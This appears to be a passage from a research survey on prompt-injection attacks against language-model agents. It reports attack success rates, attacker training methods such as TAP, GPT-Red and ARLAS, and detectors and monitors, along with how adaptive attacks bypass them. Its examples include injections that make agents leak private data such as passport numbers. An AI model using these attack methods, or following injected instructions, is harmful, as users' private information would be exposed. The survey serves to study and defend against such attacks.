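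Researchers therefore limit the attacker's access. In *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let the attacker alter a single tool result or a few unprivileged files. Hashmi and colleagues allow one injection per task.

Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The actual rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

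### Gemini before and after adversarial training

Shi and colleagues used automated attacks to produce thousands of successful injections against Gemini, Google's language model. They paired these with correct responses, in which the model carried on with the user's task, then trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs and also applied reinforcement learning. They then used three attack methods to optimise new injections against the finished model. The table shows how often the best injection from each method made the model leak a passport number in conversations that the attacker had not used for optimisation.

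| Tool | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, meaning 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. But an attacker would choose the best method, and that method still succeeded almost every time against the calendar tool. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why protection was weaker for the calendar tool.

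In a static test on 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on this test alone.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues suggest that its greater capability made the attacks written in ordinary language harder to stop. The same three attack methods helped generate the training data, so an unfamiliar method might succeed more often than the table shows.

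### OpenAI's trained attackers

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent. The attacker tries an injection in a simulator, observes the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked and repeats the process.

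This loop should expose each new agent to further attacks, but OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after the update. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

In the 2026 study, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker, GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defending models. They used about as much computation as OpenAI had spent on reinforcement learning for its recent production models. OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that on a set of scenarios outside its training, the attacker found a working attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers.

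OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of the exercise, GPT-Red's success rate per attempt against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, with no safeguards outside the model. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and refine its attacks, so this was an adaptive test. However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues don't report training it further against GPT-5.6.

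A new attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 might exceed 4%. In a separate experiment by Wallace and colleagues, attackers trained against a fixed defender did better against that defender, though worse against others. GPT-5.6 also resisted only between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on several sets of difficult attacks and scenarios withheld from training, so there is room for better attacks.

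### Training the attacker and agent together

Academic researchers have tested similar methods on smaller models. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARLAS, which trains an attacker and an agent on web tasks of up to five steps. At each step, the attacker adds text to the page and the agent chooses an action. The attacker earns a reward if the agent leaks private information, and the agent earns one if it completes the task.

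ARLAS trains each new agent against all earlier attackers, which should stop the agent from forgetting old defences as it learns new ones. The attacker trains only against the latest agent. When Wang and colleagues removed the pool of earlier attackers, the strongest attacker's success rate against the finished Gemma agent rose from 34% to 41%.

Hashmi and colleagues' AdvSim2Real trains an agent inside a model that simulates web pages. In the first stage, another language model writes tasks that the agent can solve about half the time. In the second stage, an attacker tries to disrupt tasks that the agent can already complete. The attacker earns a reward only if its injection turns a success into a failure, so it is not rewarded for the agent's ordinary mistakes.

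| Method and model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARLAS, Gemma 3 12B | Leaks under strongest training attacker | 55% | 34–37% |
| | Successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| ARLAS, Qwen3 14B | Leaks under strongest training attacker | 12% | 17% |
| | Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| AdvSim2Real, Qwen3.5-4B | Tasks completed without attack | 74.9% | 81.3% |
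| | Tasks completed under training attackers | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| | Tasks completed under Kimi-K3 | 23.0% | 30.7% |

ARLAS clearly helped Gemma against the attackers used in training, but had little effect on AgentDojo, where the tasks and attacks were unfamiliar. Qwen3 14B became no safer against the strongest attacker. Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen's uneven results to its low initial failure rate. They did not freeze the finished agents and train new attackers against them, the test that exposed weaknesses in the retrained Go programs.

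Kimi-K3, a strong language model that took no part in training, attacked the AdvSim2Real agent. It could react to the current page but did not train against the finished agent. Its attacks lowered task completion by 51.9 percentage points before the agent's training and by 50.6 afterwards, so much of the agent's improvement under attack may come from being better at the tasks in general. However, the agent kept 38% of its clean performance under attack after training, up from 31%, which is some sign of greater robustness.

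The results under the training attackers support the same interpretation. Completion rose to about 54% after the first stage, before the agent had trained on any injections. This rise was two thirds of the final gain. Yet skipping the first stage lowered the final result under attack by only 0.44 points, so either kind of training seems able to produce much of the improvement. All the results under attack come from the simulated web, and Hashmi and colleagues didn't check whether each task was still possible after the injection.

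Weak attackers produce weaker defences when used in training and weaker tests when used in evaluation, much as they do for robots. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trained language models to resist attacks on their safety rules, found that a 14-billion-parameter attacker produced a more robust defender than one with 7 billion. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection defences, two attackers trained by reinforcement learning did better against nearly every defence when given their full published training budgets instead of a smaller, matched one.

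### Classifiers and monitors

Shi and colleagues also tested defences outside the model. One filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Another defence uses a separate model to check whether the agent's response follows instructions in the retrieved text. A third compares the response only with the user's request, so the attacker's text never reaches the classifier directly. In a fourth, the agent's own model checks for an attack.

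These detectors gave only moderate protection, even against injections optimised for an undefended model. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on harmless texts, the improbability filter still let the best attack succeed more than 90% of the time.

For the adaptive test, Shi and colleagues optimised new injections against each of the four detectors and each of four defences that alter the prompt or the retrieved text. In 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one. In the other eight it did worse, probably because the defence made optimisation difficult, so the higher of the two success rates is the fairer measure.

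The most useful addition was a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information. In the calendar task, it reduced the TAP attack's success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. Against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, the rate was 6.2% with the warning and 94.6% without it. But the warning can stop an agent from sharing information when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues suspect that it works better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call, than it would against longer attacks.

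More generally, attackers who optimise against published defences can often bypass them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found for language models.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, distinguish a model's own resistance to attack from the protection added by safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and no safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The results also varied by environment. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

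The safeguards had a much larger effect on the browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. In the tests reported in the May 2026 system card, they reduced the attack success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%. If 100,000 agents read the same malicious page and the 0.5% rate applied, about 500 would still follow its instructions.

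The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against a later model, Claude Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. That result concerns Anthropic's own software and may reflect the added safeguards. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

The results of these tests also depend on the attacker. For an earlier version of its browser extension, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment and combined methods already known to work. An attacker trained against the complete system, including its safeguards, could find other methods.

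NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, although success rates differed sharply and more capable models were not consistently safer.

### Guarantees and the limits of the comparison

Large language-model agents have no equivalent of the certificates available for Atari games and simulated robots. Shi and colleagues note that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings. Randomised smoothing, for example, relies on adding noise to numbers and measuring the distance between two observations, and neither step applies directly to text such as an instruction in an email.

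The methods most similar to robust learning work inside the model, where words are represented as lists of numbers that can be changed slightly. Shi and colleagues describe two such methods from 2024. One perturbs the numerical representation of the input during training, and the other perturbs the network's hidden layers. Experiments have shown that robustness to the first kind of perturbation can carry over to attacks written in text, but this has not been proved.

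Jaques (2025), in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, describes an attacker and defender that learn through self-play. Game theory implies that the defender should be able to handle any adversarial prompt if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, but reaching it is the same difficulty that PATROL faced. The method reduced harmful outputs by 95%, with a 5% increase in refusals. ARLAS doesn't even meet the usual zero-sum condition, because both players receive −1 when the agent fails its task without leaking anything, although Wang and colleagues describe it as zero-sum.

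Another option is to restrict what a hijacked model can do. Shi and colleagues cite CaMeL, a 2025 design that treats the language model as an untrusted component and places controls around it. Like a trusted sensor on a car, these controls don't depend on the model detecting the attack. Tech Digest reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and advises organisations to focus on reducing its impact.

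Several findings from games and robots should not be applied to language-model agents. The rankings of ATLA, WocaR-RL and Advis are based on small numerical changes to robots' observations, so they don't show which method would best protect an email assistant. The loss of clean performance often seen in robots may not occur in language-model agents either. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability from adversarial training, and ARLAS raised Gemma's task completion without an attack from 38% to 56%, mainly because the agent also learned the tasks.

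Attacks may also transfer differently in language models than in simulated robots. On simulated robots, the attacker settings that worked best against one defence were rarely the best against another. In the public contest, some families of attacks worked across many language models, and attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones.

An email assistant can also act on an alarm more easily than a moving car can, because it can leave a message unsent and ask the user. OpenAI's browser agent already asks for confirmation before some purchases and emails. Confirmation protects the user only if the request makes the consequences clear and the user reads it before approving.
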